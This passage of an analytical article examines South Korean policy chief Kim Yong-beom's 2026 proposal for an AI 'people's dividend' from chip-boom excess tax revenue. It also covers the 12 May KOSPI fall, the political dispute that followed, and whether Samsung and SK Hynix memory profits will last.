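Kim cited figures that fit this explanation in another post, on 20 June. The GDP deflator, which tracks the prices of everything a country produces, had risen by more than 10%, while consumer price inflation was in the 3% range, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom Raises 'Real Estate Taxation + Alpha'*. Exported memory chips count towards the deflator but not towards consumer prices. Kim called the boom real but "unfamiliar", because the good numbers came from chips and AI rather than the economy as a whole.

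In the May post, Kim expected the first turning point to be the government's revised economic outlook, due in the second half of 2026. A higher growth forecast would change the 2027 revenue forecast and therefore the size of the budget, Asia Business Daily reports. He wanted a policy system flexible enough to handle a change this large.

This creates a problem for the dividend that Kim proposed three days later. Excess tax revenue is the amount the government collects beyond its forecast, so better forecasts would shrink it. Suppose that normal revenue is 400 trillion won a year and the boom raises it to 450 trillion for three years. If officials forecast 400 trillion in the first year, the excess is 50 trillion. If they correctly forecast 450 trillion in each of the next two years, the excess is zero, although the treasury still collects 50 trillion won more each year than it did before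 the boom.

In this example, a dividend paid strictly out of excess tax revenue would therefore stop after one year, even if Kim was right that the profits would last. Officials should learn to expect a boom sooner if it is more durable. To share lasting gains, the government would have to measure them against a baseline other than its latest revenue estimate, such as what revenue would have been on its earlier trend.

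### Few winning countries or few winning people

In this debate, the claim that AI's gains might go to only a few countries is easy to confuse with the claim that, within a country that does well, they might go to only a few people.

Kim wrote that excess profits in the AI era are concentrated "by nature", and that a country can grow richer without its wealth spreading more evenly among its people.

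In the passages that Asia Business Daily and Financial News translated, Kim came close to predicting that AI will have only a few national winners, but did not say so. He called South Korea "a rare country with an integrated supply chain" and found weaknesses in both the United States and China. He also hoped South Korea would be the first nation to use the excess profits of the AI era to improve people's lives. A reader can infer that few countries will do as well, but this is better treated as an interpretation of his argument. His remark that the industry revolves around a very small number of companies was not about nations.

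His later writing is more openly about rivalry between states. On 5 July he published a post called "AI 생산혁명론", roughly "the theory of the AI production revolution". 문 (2026), in *김용범 "기업이 AI 만들지만…전력망 만드는 건 국가의 일"*, reported that Kim wrote that the country with a system of production would probably win the AI era. The outcome would depend on which country could produce and run the most AI, most reliably and for longest. This explains what Kim thought a country needed to win, but still doesn't specify how many countries could.

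Seoulz, a site about South Korea, presents Kim's post as an argument that two companies could capture nearly all the gains from the worldwide boom in AI infrastructure. That goes well beyond his reported words. It is also hard to reconcile with his view that American companies dominate design and platforms, which are valuable parts of the AI business.

The two claims support different parts of the argument. South Korea has more money to share if few countries can supply what AI needs, and there may be a reason to share it if few South Koreans receive it. Neither claim follows from the other. A single family could collect all the profit from a country's copper mine even if a hundred countries produced copper, and a country that was the world's only producer could divide the profit evenly among its citizens.

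Kim said shareholders of memory companies, key engineers, and owners of assets in and around Seoul were likely to gain a great deal. He thought a considerable part of the middle class might feel only indirect effects, such as greater purchasing power from a stronger won, limited government transfers, and a modest rise in the value of their assets. The won had not strengthened by the first quarter. Kim compared asset owners with the middle class and did not treat the poorest households as a separate group.

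Shareholders and engineers profit from the boom directly, but Seoul's property owners profit only if the new money goes into housing. Kim feared it would, writing in his 20 June post that money had "repeatedly tended to flow into the real estate market" and that he could not say with confidence that this time would be different, according to Herald Business. On 26 June he told a YouTube programme that profits from the chip boom were driving gentrification in Seoul, Herald Business also reported. A household with no chip shares could then be worse off than before, because it would face higher housing costs without any of the chip income that pushed them up.

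On 24 June, at a debate held by the Kwanhun Club, a journalists' association, Kim called the wider problem "K-shaped growth". In this kind of growth, he said, the state becomes rich while some citizens drift away from the growth, and good economic figures do nothing to reduce people's anxiety about the future, 문 reported. The diverging arms of the K represent the people who rise and the people who fall behind.

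### What Kim left open

Kim wrote that the principle mattered more than any individual programme, but the uses he listed were tied to other parts of his post. He doubted that policies that only preserved jobs could keep an economy lively while AI quickly replaced routine work, so he discussed guaranteeing everyone one chance in life to start a business, with a safety net for those who failed. One of the uses he listed, start-up assets for young people, fit that plan.

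Kim proposed supporting artists for a similar reason. He argued that as AI takes over production and execution, people are left with relationships, feeling, expression and meaning. He therefore saw spending on the arts and local communities as a way both to distribute income and to build a strategic industry. In a proposal separate from the dividend, he also called for more immigration of technical experts and of care workers for an ageing population.

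His examples need money for different lengths of time, so the table separates those that a single large windfall could pay for from those that would need a continuing source of money.

| Use Kim mentioned | Could one large windfall pay for it? |
|---|---|
| Start-up assets for young people | Yes, for one or more age groups; later groups would need new money |
| Education accounts for the move to an AI economy | Yes, for people who receive an account before the money runs out |
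| Paying down the national debt | Yes, and lower interest costs would continue afterwards |
| A state investment fund | Yes, though only the returns would be available every year if the fund is to last |
| Support for artists | Yes for one-off grants, no for a permanent programme |
| Basic income for farming and fishing communities | Only for a limited period |
| Larger pensions for the elderly | Only for a limited period |

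Kim described the aim as a return to all citizens, but these uses would also reach very different people. A basic income for rural communities gives nothing directly to a city worker, and a start-up grant for the young gives nothing to a pensioner. A fund or a lower national debt might benefit everyone in some sense, but nobody would receive a payment they could recognize as their share. Until someone chooses among these programmes, it is unclear who would receive the money, and "all citizens" mainly describes whose money Kim thought it was.

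By late June, Kim was asking for a public discussion about how to balance investment for the future, saving and welfare, according to 문's report on the Kwanhun Club debate. In early July he emphasized investment, saying in 이데일리's *김용범 "'韓경제 스케일 달라졌다…4755조 투자, 국가 패러다임 문제"* (2026) that the country should put money into future industries and young people so that it could produce more and have a larger surplus to reinvest.

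### Lasting profits or one windfall

Kim proposes a people's dividend only if there is excess tax revenue. There could be excess revenue to distribute even if he is wrong about AI infrastructure. If he is right but officials have already included the revenue in their forecasts, there is no excess, as in the example above.

The forecast of a technology monopoly economy depends on profits lasting for many years, as does a regular payment funded from each year's government revenue. But the case for a rule for using excess revenue can rest on a single boom. If a strategic position in the supply chain produced record excess revenue, Kim wrote, how to use the money would be "not a matter of choice but a design issue". By his account, the government spent the excess from the 2021 and 2022 chip boom as it came, with no guiding principle. He thought the current boom could be far larger and that wasting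 it in the same way would be worse.

Park Su-young, a People Power Party lawmaker, objected that the semiconductor industry is cyclical and no one knows when the current boom will end, Financial News reports. This is a strong objection to promising larger pensions out of chip taxes, because pensioners would still expect the money in a slump. But it is a weak argument against a rule for windfalls, since a short boom would give the country more reason to decide quickly how much to save. Park and Kim could both want such a rule even if they disagreed completely about how long the profits will last.

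A state investment fund is the obvious way to turn a temporary gain into a lasting one. Kim cited Norway's fund, which holds oil money, but conceded that South Korea's situation was different in nature. If one year's excess were 50 trillion won, paying it out at once would give each of the country's roughly 52 million people about 960,000 won. In a fund earning 3% a year above inflation, the same money would produce 1.5 trillion won a year, or about 29,000 won each. One windfall could not come close to financing a basic income for everyone, and it would take several years of windfalls before the annual payment was noticeable. Kim's larger ambition, a new social contract for the AI era, therefore depends on lasting profits, although a modest rule for using windfalls does not.

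An opinion column in the Taipei Times (2026) suggested that the proposal could be premature, since the chipmakers were still proving how durable the boom was. It also described Kim as looking for ways to offset the harm AI may do to employment. Kim's post mentions jobs, chiefly where he discusses entrepreneurship and culture. But his main argument for a dividend is based on who receives the chip profits and who built the industry, and it does not depend on AI destroying jobs.

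### Does concentration create a duty to share?

Concentrated income alone does not entitle the public to a share of it. Suppose a singer becomes extremely rich by selling tickets to millions of people. That income is highly concentrated, but most people would want a further reason before agreeing that the public was owed a share beyond the tax that everyone pays. They might say that such large gaps in wealth are harmful, that luck played too big a part, or that others did much of the work.

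A duty based only on concentration would also extend much further than Kim wanted. If South Korea is one of very few countries to profit from AI infrastructure, the same duty would require it to share with countries that have no chip industry, and perhaps with the foreign customers who paid scarcity prices for memory. Kim proposed to return the gains to South Korean citizens, so he needs another premise to explain why only they have a claim.

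Kim said the proposal's legitimacy came from the industrial base, which the public helped to build. That argument would apply even if the profits were spread evenly across thousands of companies, and it is the part of his case he defended least. Workers, teachers and taxpayers did help build the economy in which Samsung and SK Hynix grew, but the workers and teachers received wages, taxpayers received public services, and the two companies pay taxes themselves. To establish a claim on today's profits, Kim would have to show that part of the public's contribution is still unpaid, or that the public resembles an early investor who keeps a stake in later profits.

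Shared history also does not determine how large the return should be or whether everyone should get the same amount. People did not all contribute equally over the half century. Democratic lawmaker Moon Geum-joo used reasoning close to Kim's to argue that rural communities in particular should get part of the gains.

Kim also gave a practical reason for sharing the excess profits. He wrote that spending part of them on social stability and the costs of transition is more than redistribution, and called it "a type of system maintenance cost", according to The Star's *South Korea floats AI profit social tax as tech giants boom*, an AFP report. On this view, sharing protects the system that produces the profits, so someone who rejects his argument from history could still accept this one. But it supports spending only as much as stability requires, on the people most likely to lose from the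 change, who may be a much smaller group than all citizens.

In the July post, Kim moved further towards practical reasons. He described a production revolution as a historic shift in which the cost, time and scale of production change together. According to Sung (2026), in *Chief Presidential Secretary for Policy Kim Yong-beom*, he said the state's three tasks in it were to build the infrastructure for production, renew the country's capacity to produce, and put the gains back into production. Data centres need electricity and chip factories need water. Kim wrote that companies can make AI, but the state has to build power grids, prepare industrial sites and organize supply chains.

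This adds a present-day contribution to the historical one. The same reply applies, since companies pay for the electricity and water they use. But a state that builds a grid years before the customers arrive takes a risk, and electricity bills may not fully compensate it for that risk.

In July, Kim repeated that AI raises productivity but the market does not automatically share the gains. He now described welfare as an investment that connects excess profits to the next generation's productive capacity and to social trust. 문 read this as a return to his May proposal, but the reasoning has changed. In May he emphasised what citizens had already built, which supports giving everyone a return. An investment has to be judged by its results. If retraining accounts raise future output and equal cash payments do not, the July argument supports the accounts, regardless of how much citizens contributed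 to the industrial base.

These arguments don't need to be as strong if the dividend comes from tax that the companies already owe. The government will have that revenue whether or not citizens have a special claim on the companies' profits, so Kim would have to show only that a dividend is a better use of it than alternatives such as repaying debt or improving schools. The concentration of the gains could be one good reason to prefer a dividend. A new levy on the companies would need a stronger justification, because it would take money they would otherwise keep. Kim's wording made it hard to tell which justification he was offering. He made the dividend conditional on excess tax revenue, but he also wrote repeatedly about returning "excess profits".

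## Company profits or tax revenue: the dispute and the stock market fall of 12 May

The phrase "excess profits" suggested to readers of Kim's post that Samsung and SK Hynix would face a new levy, while "excess tax revenue" suggested a choice about how to spend tax the companies already owed. South Korean share prices fell sharply the morning after the post, and by evening politicians and investors were arguing about what Kim had meant and whether he had caused the fall.

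### Two readings of the same post

The interpretation that Kim meant company profits starts with the passage in which he named the people's dividend. After describing how Norway saved its oil revenue, he asked, "How do we institutionalize structural excess profits for society?", and gave "that principle" its provisional name, in Financial News' translation. He also wrote that the key question of the AI era was how to "socially stabilize excess profits". Neither sentence mentions tax, and a reader who saw only these lines could easily take them as a claim on the companies' profits.

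Elsewhere Kim wrote explicitly about tax. He argued that if the boom led to "record-high excess tax revenue", the country had to plan how to use "that money", and his example of past waste was the excess tax revenue of 2021 and 2022. He also wrote that without excess tax revenue the dividend was "a fantasy". This is the best evidence that he meant tax revenue, because a dividend paid from a new levy would not depend on ordinary taxes exceeding the forecast.

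The two phrases can also describe the same money at different stages, since unusually high profits produce the unexpected tax revenue. Kim may have written "excess profits" when thinking about where the gains came from and "excess tax revenue" when thinking about how the state would collect them. But he never explained this, and headlines used only one of the phrases. Asia Business Daily headlined its first report with a call for "a National Dividend for AI Excess Profits". According to Korea Economic Daily's *Lee Says Kim's AI Dividend Proposal Was About Extra Tax Revenue*, Kim's repeated use of "excess profit" and "surplus earnings" led the opposition and some investors to conclude that he wanted to use the chipmakers' profits.

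On 12 May Kim told several news organisations that he was proposing a use for the additional revenue that existing taxes would bring in, not a windfall tax (a special tax on unusually high profits), Asia Business Daily reports. His side later described the source of the money a little more broadly, as additional tax revenue "and other fiscal capacity", according to *President Lee Calls Reports on Kim Yong-beom's Remarks About Corporate Excess Profits* (Sung, 2026).

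Shareholders had good reason to care whether the dividend would come from company profits or tax revenue. Samsung was forecast at the time to make an operating profit of roughly 330 trillion won in 2026, and SK Hynix roughly 239 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korean official proposes 'citizen dividend' payouts from AI windfall*. A 10% levy on those profits would cost the two companies about 57 trillion won in one year. Investors were also watching Samsung's largest union, which was demanding 15% of operating profit as bonuses and was in its second day of government-mediated talks.

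### The trading day by the clock

The KOSPI had closed at a little over 7,822 on 11 May, before Kim published the post.

| 12 May | KOSPI | Change from the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 7,953.41 | up 1.7% |
| High, in early trading | 7,999.67 | up 2.3% |
| Low, after the turn at around 10 a.m. | 7,421.71 | down 5.1% |
| Close | 7,643.15 | down 2.3% |

Shares rose early in the morning, helped by gains in American chip shares. Samsung reached a record 291,500 won and SK Hynix a record 1,967,000 won, and the index came within a third of a point of 8,000. Investors suddenly began selling after 10 a.m., and the index fell 578 points, or 7.2%, from its high to its low. It then recovered part of the loss, although Asia Business Daily reports that it weakened again in the afternoon. It was the index's first daily fall in six sessions.

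Foreign investors sold 5.6 trillion won more in shares on the main market than they bought, and institutions sold a net 1.2 trillion, according to Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Closes Down Over 2% at 7,640* (2026). South Korean individuals bought almost all of these shares. Korea Economic Daily's *Kospi Falls 2.3% to 7,643 After Nearly Touching 8,000* gave a later count of 6.6 trillion won in net foreign sales.

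### Whether the post caused the fall

Bloomberg linked the market's fall to Kim's Facebook post. The post "fueled sharp swings" as investors struggled to work out what Kim was proposing, and the market recovered some of its losses after he clarified that he meant excess tax revenue, according to Bloomberg Tax. Homin Lee, a strategist at Lombard Odier in Singapore, took the speed of the fall as a sign that Kim's unexpected comment had triggered it, according to razomua.media's *Facebook Post Crashed South Korean Kospi by 5%*. Bloomberg also mentioned the market's dependence on two chip stocks, the size of that year's rally and foreign selling, so it did not treat the post as the only cause.

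The timing of Kim's post complicates the claim that it caused the fall. Kim published it late on 11 May, around midnight according to Korea Economic Daily. The market opened about nine hours later, rose, and began to fall only after another hour. Some reports obscured this by getting the order of events wrong. Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Plunges... Foreign Media Cite Yongbum Kim's AI National Dividend Proposal* says the index plunged "immediately after" Kim posted.

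This gap weakens Bloomberg's explanation but doesn't rule it out. The post was long and in Korean, and most of the selling came from foreigners, who may have learned of it only through English headlines. Razomua.media, a Ukrainian news site, reports that news of the post began to spread at around 10 a.m., which would closely match the turn in the market. But the site probably has no first-hand knowledge of Korean trading, and it gives no source for the time. The time when the first English headline reached traders would be much better evidence.

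Analysts at South Korean brokerages mostly blamed an overheated market. Between the start of May and the close on 11 May, the KOSPI had risen 18.5%, Samsung 29.5% and SK Hynix 46.2%. Han Ji-young of Kiwoom Securities told Korea Economic Daily that money had concentrated too heavily in chip shares and that investors were now taking profits. Han said the catalysts were foreign selling, the war between the United States and Iran, and caution before the US inflation figures for April. *KOSPI Ends Lower After Briefly Hitting 7,999* (Seo, 2026) reports that Yang Ji-hwan, head of research at Daishin Securities, pointed to stalled talks between Washington and Tehran and a surge in long-term bond yields in the United States and Japan. Some selling was probably mechanical, because a fund that aims to keep a fixed share of its money in Samsung has to sell when Samsung shares rise faster than its other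 holdings.

These explanations also fail to account for why prices turned at 10 a.m., because traders already knew about the war, the bond yields and the coming inflation report when they pushed the index up at the open. Profit-taking explains the timing a little better, because a round number such as 8,000 is a natural place to sell. A similar reversal happened on 7 May, four days before the post, when the KOSPI passed 7,500 for the first time, foreigners began selling, and the index turned within about 20 minutes of the open, according to Financial News (2026). That reversal was much milder, though, with the index down only 0.55% at 10.40 a.m.

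A larger fall came on 15 May, four days after the post and three days after Kim's clarification. The index rose above 8,000 in early trading and then closed down 6.1%, with net foreign sales of 6.3 trillion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Is It the "8,000-Point Curse"?*. The market could therefore fall by 5% or more that month without a new surprise from Kim.

Closing prices on 12 May are some evidence that investors did not expect a levy on chip profits. If they had, Samsung and SK Hynix should have fallen more than companies that would not have to pay it. Samsung fell 2.3% and SK Hynix 2.4%, while securities firms fell 6.3%, construction 5.0% and chemicals 3.6%. These industries are a better comparison than the index, which fell about as much as the two chipmakers but is largely determined by them because of their size. On the main market, 733 stocks declined and 146 rose.

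That counts somewhat against the levy explanation, but closing prices are a crude test. Kim had denied wanting a levy before the close, so the chipmakers' shares may have recovered what they lost when investors feared one. Prices at the low point would be more informative. The figures also fit poorly with the profit-taking explanation, because the shares that had risen most should then have fallen most as well.

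The recovery is equally hard to interpret, because investors reassured by Kim's clarification would have been buying at the same time as bargain hunters. Bloomberg credited the clarification, while Kang Jin-hyuk of Shinhan Investment & Securities told Financial News (*KOSPI Composite Index closes at 7,643.15*, 2026) that bargain hunters had bought because they thought prices had fallen too far.

Comparing minute-by-minute prices with the timing of the first English reports and Kim's clarification could narrow down the cause of the fall. Chip share prices in Tokyo and Taipei at 10 a.m. would also help. If they fell at the same minute, the cause was probably not a South Korean policy idea. If only South Korean shares fell, and the chipmakers fell first, the post would be a much more likely cause. Even then, the data would show when people sold but not why, and some investors might have already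 wanted to take profits and used the headline as a reason to sell.

Most plausibly, the market was already vulnerable to a fall, and news of the post may have set off or deepened the morning's selling. There is not enough evidence to estimate how much of the loss it caused. Any effect on the index as a whole was brief, because it closed at a record high the next day, according to Asia Business Daily's *Started Lower, Then Rebounded* (2026).

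### The political response

South Korea's local elections were about three weeks away, on 3 June, and the opposition was already campaigning. Park Su-young of the People Power Party accused the presidential office of moving towards socialism and called the idea a "corporate profit distribution system". Song Eon-seok, the party's leader in parliament, blamed the fall in share prices on a "shocking anti-market view" of corporate profits. At a campaign event in North Gyeongsang province, party leader Jang Dong-hyuk asked whether taking and redistributing what companies earn was not "something only a communist party would do". All three politicians assumed the proposal meant distributing company profits. Their criticism has much less force if it meant spending tax revenue, since every government spends corporate tax.

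The presidential office distanced itself from Kim on 12 May, calling his post a personal opinion "unrelated to any internal discussion or review", according to Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office on Kim Yongbeom's National Dividend Proposal*. razomua.media reports that the statement came after trading had closed. If so, it cannot have helped the market recover that day. The statement also left open whether the president agreed with his policy chief.

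President Lee responded on 13 May in a post on X that shared a news report about Park's criticism. He wrote that Kim had been talking about distributing the excess tax revenue from the AI industry's excess profits. Some media, he said, had edited this into a call to distribute the profits themselves, which he called "malicious fake news".

Translations of Lee's post differ on whether he said the government was reviewing a plan to distribute the revenue. In Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026), he writes that "the government is reviewing a plan" to do so, which would contradict his office's statement of the day before. In Sung's translation, Lee says only that Kim had talked about such a review. Sung's version is more likely to be accurate, because it fits both the office's statement and Kim's post.

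Lee was probably right about what Kim meant. Lee's charge of malice is less convincing, at least as a general explanation, because Kim himself had used the dividend's name for excess profits, and a hurried reporter could have misread him in good faith.

Democratic lawmakers argued that the proposal concerned tax revenue, not company profits, but did not commit to the dividend. Ahn Do-geol, who sits on the parliamentary finance committee, wrote that the proposal was "not about the government forcibly sharing corporate profits" and accused critics of red-baiting. On 14 May the party's chief spokesperson, Kang Jun-hyun, said it was "utterly absurd" to call the idea socialism or blame it for the KOSPI's plunge, according to Financial News' *Ruling Party Says, "It Makes No Sense That Semiconductor Dividends Would Send* (2026). Jung Cheong-rae, then party leader, said the party had not discussed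 the matter with the government and that scholars should study it first. One ruling-party official told Asia Business Daily that at such a sensitive time a single word from a presidential aide could be taken as a policy signal.

Also on 14 May, the presidential office sent Bloomberg a letter demanding a correction and an apology. The office wrote that Kim had never called for redistributing company profits and that Bloomberg's framing had "caused market confusion and negatively impacted investor sentiment", according to Asia Business Daily's *Blue House Protests Bloomberg's "Distorted Reporting on AI National Dividend"*. It also objected to the suggestion that Kim had been late to clarify his position. By blaming Bloomberg, the office came close to accepting that news of the dividend had moved share prices, an idea the party's spokesperson dismissed the same day.

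The opposition then made the letter a campaign issue. Jang wrote on 16 May that investors who had lost money were the ones with a grievance, and that Kim's repeated use of "excess profits" and his Norwegian example revealed his real intentions. Another party spokesperson called the distinction between excess profits and excess tax revenue "wordplay", according to Asia Business Daily's *Democratic Party*. The distinction is real, and in the example above it is worth tens of trillions of won to the companies. The Norwegian example is also weak evidence of Kim's intentions, because he had cited Norway for how it saved revenue the state already had.

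According to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Praises Bloomberg's Correction on 'National Dividend'*, Bloomberg issued a correction stating that Kim had proposed using excess tax revenue generated from AI profits. On 21 May, Lee praised Bloomberg for the correction and urged South Korean media that had refused to correct their own reports to follow its example.

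## Whether the profits will last

A permanent people's dividend, unlike a one-off payment, would need chip profits to stay high for many years, or at least to stay well above their old level during a slump. On 28 May 2026, Shin Hyun-song, governor of the Bank of Korea, the country's central bank, said the improvement in the whole economy "will ultimately depend on how long the current semiconductor cycle lasts", according to The Korea Times' *BOK lifts 2026 growth forecast to 2.6% from 2%* (2026).

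### How earlier memory booms ended

Samsung and SK Hynix went through two booms and two slumps between 2017 and 2023. The operating profits below come from their annual accounts and are rounded to the nearest trillion won.

| Trillion won | Samsung, whole group | Samsung, chip division | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54 | 35 | 14 |
| 2018 | 59 | 45 | 21 |
| 2019 | 28 | 14 | 3 |
| 2020 | 36 | 19 | 5 |
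| 2021 | 52 | 29 | 12 |
| 2022 | 43 | 24 | 7 |
| 2023 | 7 | −15 | −8 |
| 2024 | 33 | 15 | 23 |
| 2025 | 44 | 25 | 47 |

SK Hynix's profit fell by 87% in 2019, right after a record year. It made 6.5 trillion won in the third quarter of 2018, its best quarter yet, and 1.4 trillion two quarters later. In 2023 both SK Hynix and Samsung's chip division lost money, and Samsung as a whole stayed in profit only because of its phones and other businesses.

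Memory booms have tended to end in oversupply. As 박 (2026) summarises the cycle in *SK하이닉스 곽노정 "최대 실적보다 중요한 건 사업 구조 변화"*, demand outgrows supply, makers expand production, and the extra output creates a glut that lowers prices. Much of the problem comes from the time it takes to build plants. Each maker decides to expand while prices are high, without knowing how much its competitors will build, and the new plants open years later, when demand may have changed.

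Customers amplify swings in the memory market by stockpiling when they fear a shortage and drawing down their stocks when they expect prices to fall. Orders can therefore drop sharply while use hardly changes. Makers are slow to cut output because most of their costs are fixed, and any price above the cost of materials and power still brings in some cash.

Cloud companies drove the boom of 2017 and 2018 by buying memory for new data centres, and it ended when they cut orders to use up what they had already bought. The present boom depends on many of the same customers, so it could end the same way. The next boom came during the pandemic, when people bought computers to work and study at home. KDI attributes the slump that followed to a plunge in demand after the pandemic. The contract price of a standard PC memory chip fell by about two-thirds in each slump.

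Recoveries can be just as quick. SK Hynix lost 1.8 trillion won in the third quarter of 2023 and earned 7 trillion in the same quarter a year later, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit*.

The Bank of Korea dates the current worldwide chip upturn from March 2023, according to Financial News' *How long will the semiconductor boom last?* (2026), so it was 45 months old by December 2026. Past upturns have lasted around two years, a deputy governor of the bank noted in Deep News' *Bank of Korea Forecasts Semiconductor Boom to Last* (2025). But the current upturn's age is weak evidence that it will end soon, because the early part was a recovery from heavy losses and the steep price rises that produced the windfall began only in late 2025.

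### The case for a lasting change

Lee Seung-woo, the Eugene Investment analyst, argues in the KDI issue that buyers now value memory differently. Computer makers used to set aside a fixed part of the budget for memory and buy whatever that allowed. In an AI system, the amount and speed of memory limit what the system can do, so a buyer who wants better performance has to spend more on it. Memory made up an average of 24% of worldwide chip sales over the past fifty years, and Lee expects its share to reach between the high 40s and 50% in 2026.

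But Lee doesn't expect the cycle to disappear. He writes that more investment will bring more supply and that prices will then waver, which he calls the industry's fate. His claim seems to be about the level around which profits will rise and fall.

SK Hynix goes further and forecasts a shortage through 2030. According to Nam, the company argues that AI is already raising productivity and creating revenue, which leads to more use and more data centres. It also argues that businesses of all kinds and national governments are joining the few large companies that invested first. It expects robots and self-driving cars to add to demand later, according to *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026). Kim described nearly the same stages in his May post.

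SK Hynix's managers told analysts that they expect cloud companies to increase their capital spending by more than 60% in 2027, according to 董 (2026), *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. They expect the DRAM demand that the industry can meet to grow by a mid-20s percentage that year, and NAND by a high-teens percentage. They also argued that more factories do not necessarily mean more supply, because HBM takes more resources to make and finer processes no longer add as much output as they used to. If these forecasts are right, buyers' budgets will grow much faster than the quantity of memory they can buy.

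SK Hynix sees its customers' plans before anyone outside the industry does, so its forecast deserves some weight. But it also benefits if customers believe the forecast, since those who expect a shortage until 2030 are more likely to sign five-year contracts. Its view has also changed quickly. In October 2025 it expected HBM to stay scarce through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily, and a year later it extended the forecast to memory in general and to 2030. Samsung's October 2026 forecast that demand would outpace supply covered only the period through 2027, according to Fortune's *Samsung reports record $80.5 billion quarterly profit as AI chip demand surges* (2026).

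### How far long-term agreements fix the price

In a long-term agreement, a customer secures memory for several years on agreed price terms. In July, SK hynix (2026) reported agreements with around ten key customers, and by late October it had 14. Nam describes all 14 as cloud companies, but Korean reports of the same earnings call describe them as major customers that include cloud companies.

The agreements usually run for five years and cover more than half of SK Hynix's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company also said that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes sales still under negotiation (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"*). SK Hynix plans to keep a similar share of its capacity under contract in later years and to use the rest flexibly as the market changes.

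These agreements fix volume more firmly than price. The price moves with the market inside a range that SK Hynix negotiates with each customer, and customers pay deposits to back their purchase plans, according to *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권, 2026). How well the agreements protect profits in a slump therefore depends on how low the range goes. Suppose a unit of memory costs 20 won to make and sells for 100 won, a profit of 80 won, and half of all output is under contract. The table shows what happens if the market price falls to 40 won.

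| Contract terms (invented) | Price of the contracted half | Price of the rest | Average profit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Range of 50–150 won | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| Range of 80–120 won | 80 | 40 | 40 |

A narrow price range protects half of the original profit, while a wide one makes little difference. The narrow range also costs the seller more in a boom, because it caps the price at 120 won even if the market price rises to 200. SK Hynix told investors about the ranges but didn't disclose their limits, so outsiders can't calculate how much the ranges protect its profits.

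The outcome also depends on whether SK Hynix enforces its contracts. In the last row, customers pay twice the market price for contracted memory, so they would have a strong reason to ask for new terms. SK Hynix could keep their deposits or hold them to the contract, but it might well give way because it also wants to sell them the next generation of HBM.

HBM prices are firmer in the short run. SK Hynix has already settled 2027 prices and volumes with its main HBM customers, according to *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"* (박, 2026).

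Contracts could also make a glut less likely, because SK Hynix would know how much its customers intend to buy before it installs equipment. This helps if makers used to overbuild because they could not see demand coming, but much less if customers overestimate how much AI people will pay for, since makers would then build too much capacity anyway. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand*, writes that boom and bust is giving way "for now" to something closer to a contracted business, and the "for now" seems justified.

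### What could bring prices down

Chipmakers are adding supply. SK Hynix plans to bring M15X to full capacity by the end of 2026, open its first Yongin factory in 2027 and invest considerably more that year than in 2026. It expects its DRAM shipments to grow by a mid-20s percentage from the third quarter of 2026 to the fourth. If it supplies about a third of the world's DRAM, that would add roughly 8% to worldwide shipments, so output is less constrained than it was at the start of the year. Ahn Hong-sang, who heads the industry ministry's semiconductor division, writes in the KDI issue that Micron and China's CXMT are also investing heavily to expand capacity.

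SK Hynix says it can avoid a glut by controlling how fast it expands. It will build the shells of its new factories early, open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026). This would spare it the cost of idle machines. But a finished shell lets a company add output faster, and if several chipmakers have shells ready when prices are high, each will be tempted to equip its own before the others do.

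Chinese makers may be harder to deter than in earlier cycles. In a study of 26 November, the Bank of Korea observed that leading makers used to increase supply when newcomers threatened to enter, which held down prices and made entry less attractive. *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러"* (홍, 2026) reports that this time prices rose even as supply grew, and that Chinese companies are entering the market. High prices can therefore help end a shortage by attracting new producers, even if Samsung and SK Hynix limit their own expansion.

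The bank's main concern about demand is that AI companies are building data centres for revenue they have not yet earned. That revenue may come late. The bank cites the view that, in the short term, most consumers will use AI for little beyond general tasks such as searching, summarising and translating, and some businesses are already switching to cheaper AI because of the cost. AI companies also increasingly use complicated financing arrangements that keep debt off their balance sheets, so tighter credit could reduce chip orders even if AI use held steady. Long-term agreements offer limited protection, because the cloud companies that signed them are the ones whose spending is in doubt.

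Engineers can also make AI systems use less memory. They can often store each of a model's parameters in one byte instead of two with little loss of quality, so a model that filled six HBM4 stacks would need only three. But if halving the memory needed for each answer makes AI cheap enough that people ask for three times as many answers, total demand for memory still grows by half. Demand falls only if use grows more slowly than efficiency, and nobody can tell from the design of the models whether it will.

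Some customers are considering HBM stacks of eight layers instead of twelve, and it is disputed whether this reflects weaker demand or scarce supply. SK Hynix attributes it to scarcity, saying that customers ask for more than twice the HBM it can supply and want to spread what they get over more processors. The loss of capacity per stack is small because each layer of the next generation, HBM4E, holds more. By the specifications KDI lists, eight layers of HBM4E hold 32 gigabytes, compared with 36 for twelve layers of HBM4. However, requests are a poor measure of demand in a shortage, since customers who expect to receive half of what they order have a reason to ask for double.

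### What forecasters expect

Outside forecasters mostly publish growth rates for the whole economy, which are only an indirect guide to chip profits. The two investment banks' figures below come from Lee Hyo-jin (2026), *Global banks split on Korea's 2027 growth outlook*. The other figures come from 이 (2026), *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'⋯낙관 시나리오도 뛰어넘게 한 '반도체'*.

| Forecaster | South Korean growth in 2027 |
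|---|---|
| Bank of Korea | 4.1% |
| KDI | 3.9% |
| Barclays | 3.4% |
| International Monetary Fund | 3.3% |
| Nomura | 2.9% |

None of these forecasters expects the economy to crash in 2027, and the Bank of Korea still expects growth of 3.0% in 2028. The central bank and the investment banks disagree more about how much the boom will raise household spending than about when it will end, so Nomura's lower forecast is not a prediction that chip prices will fall.

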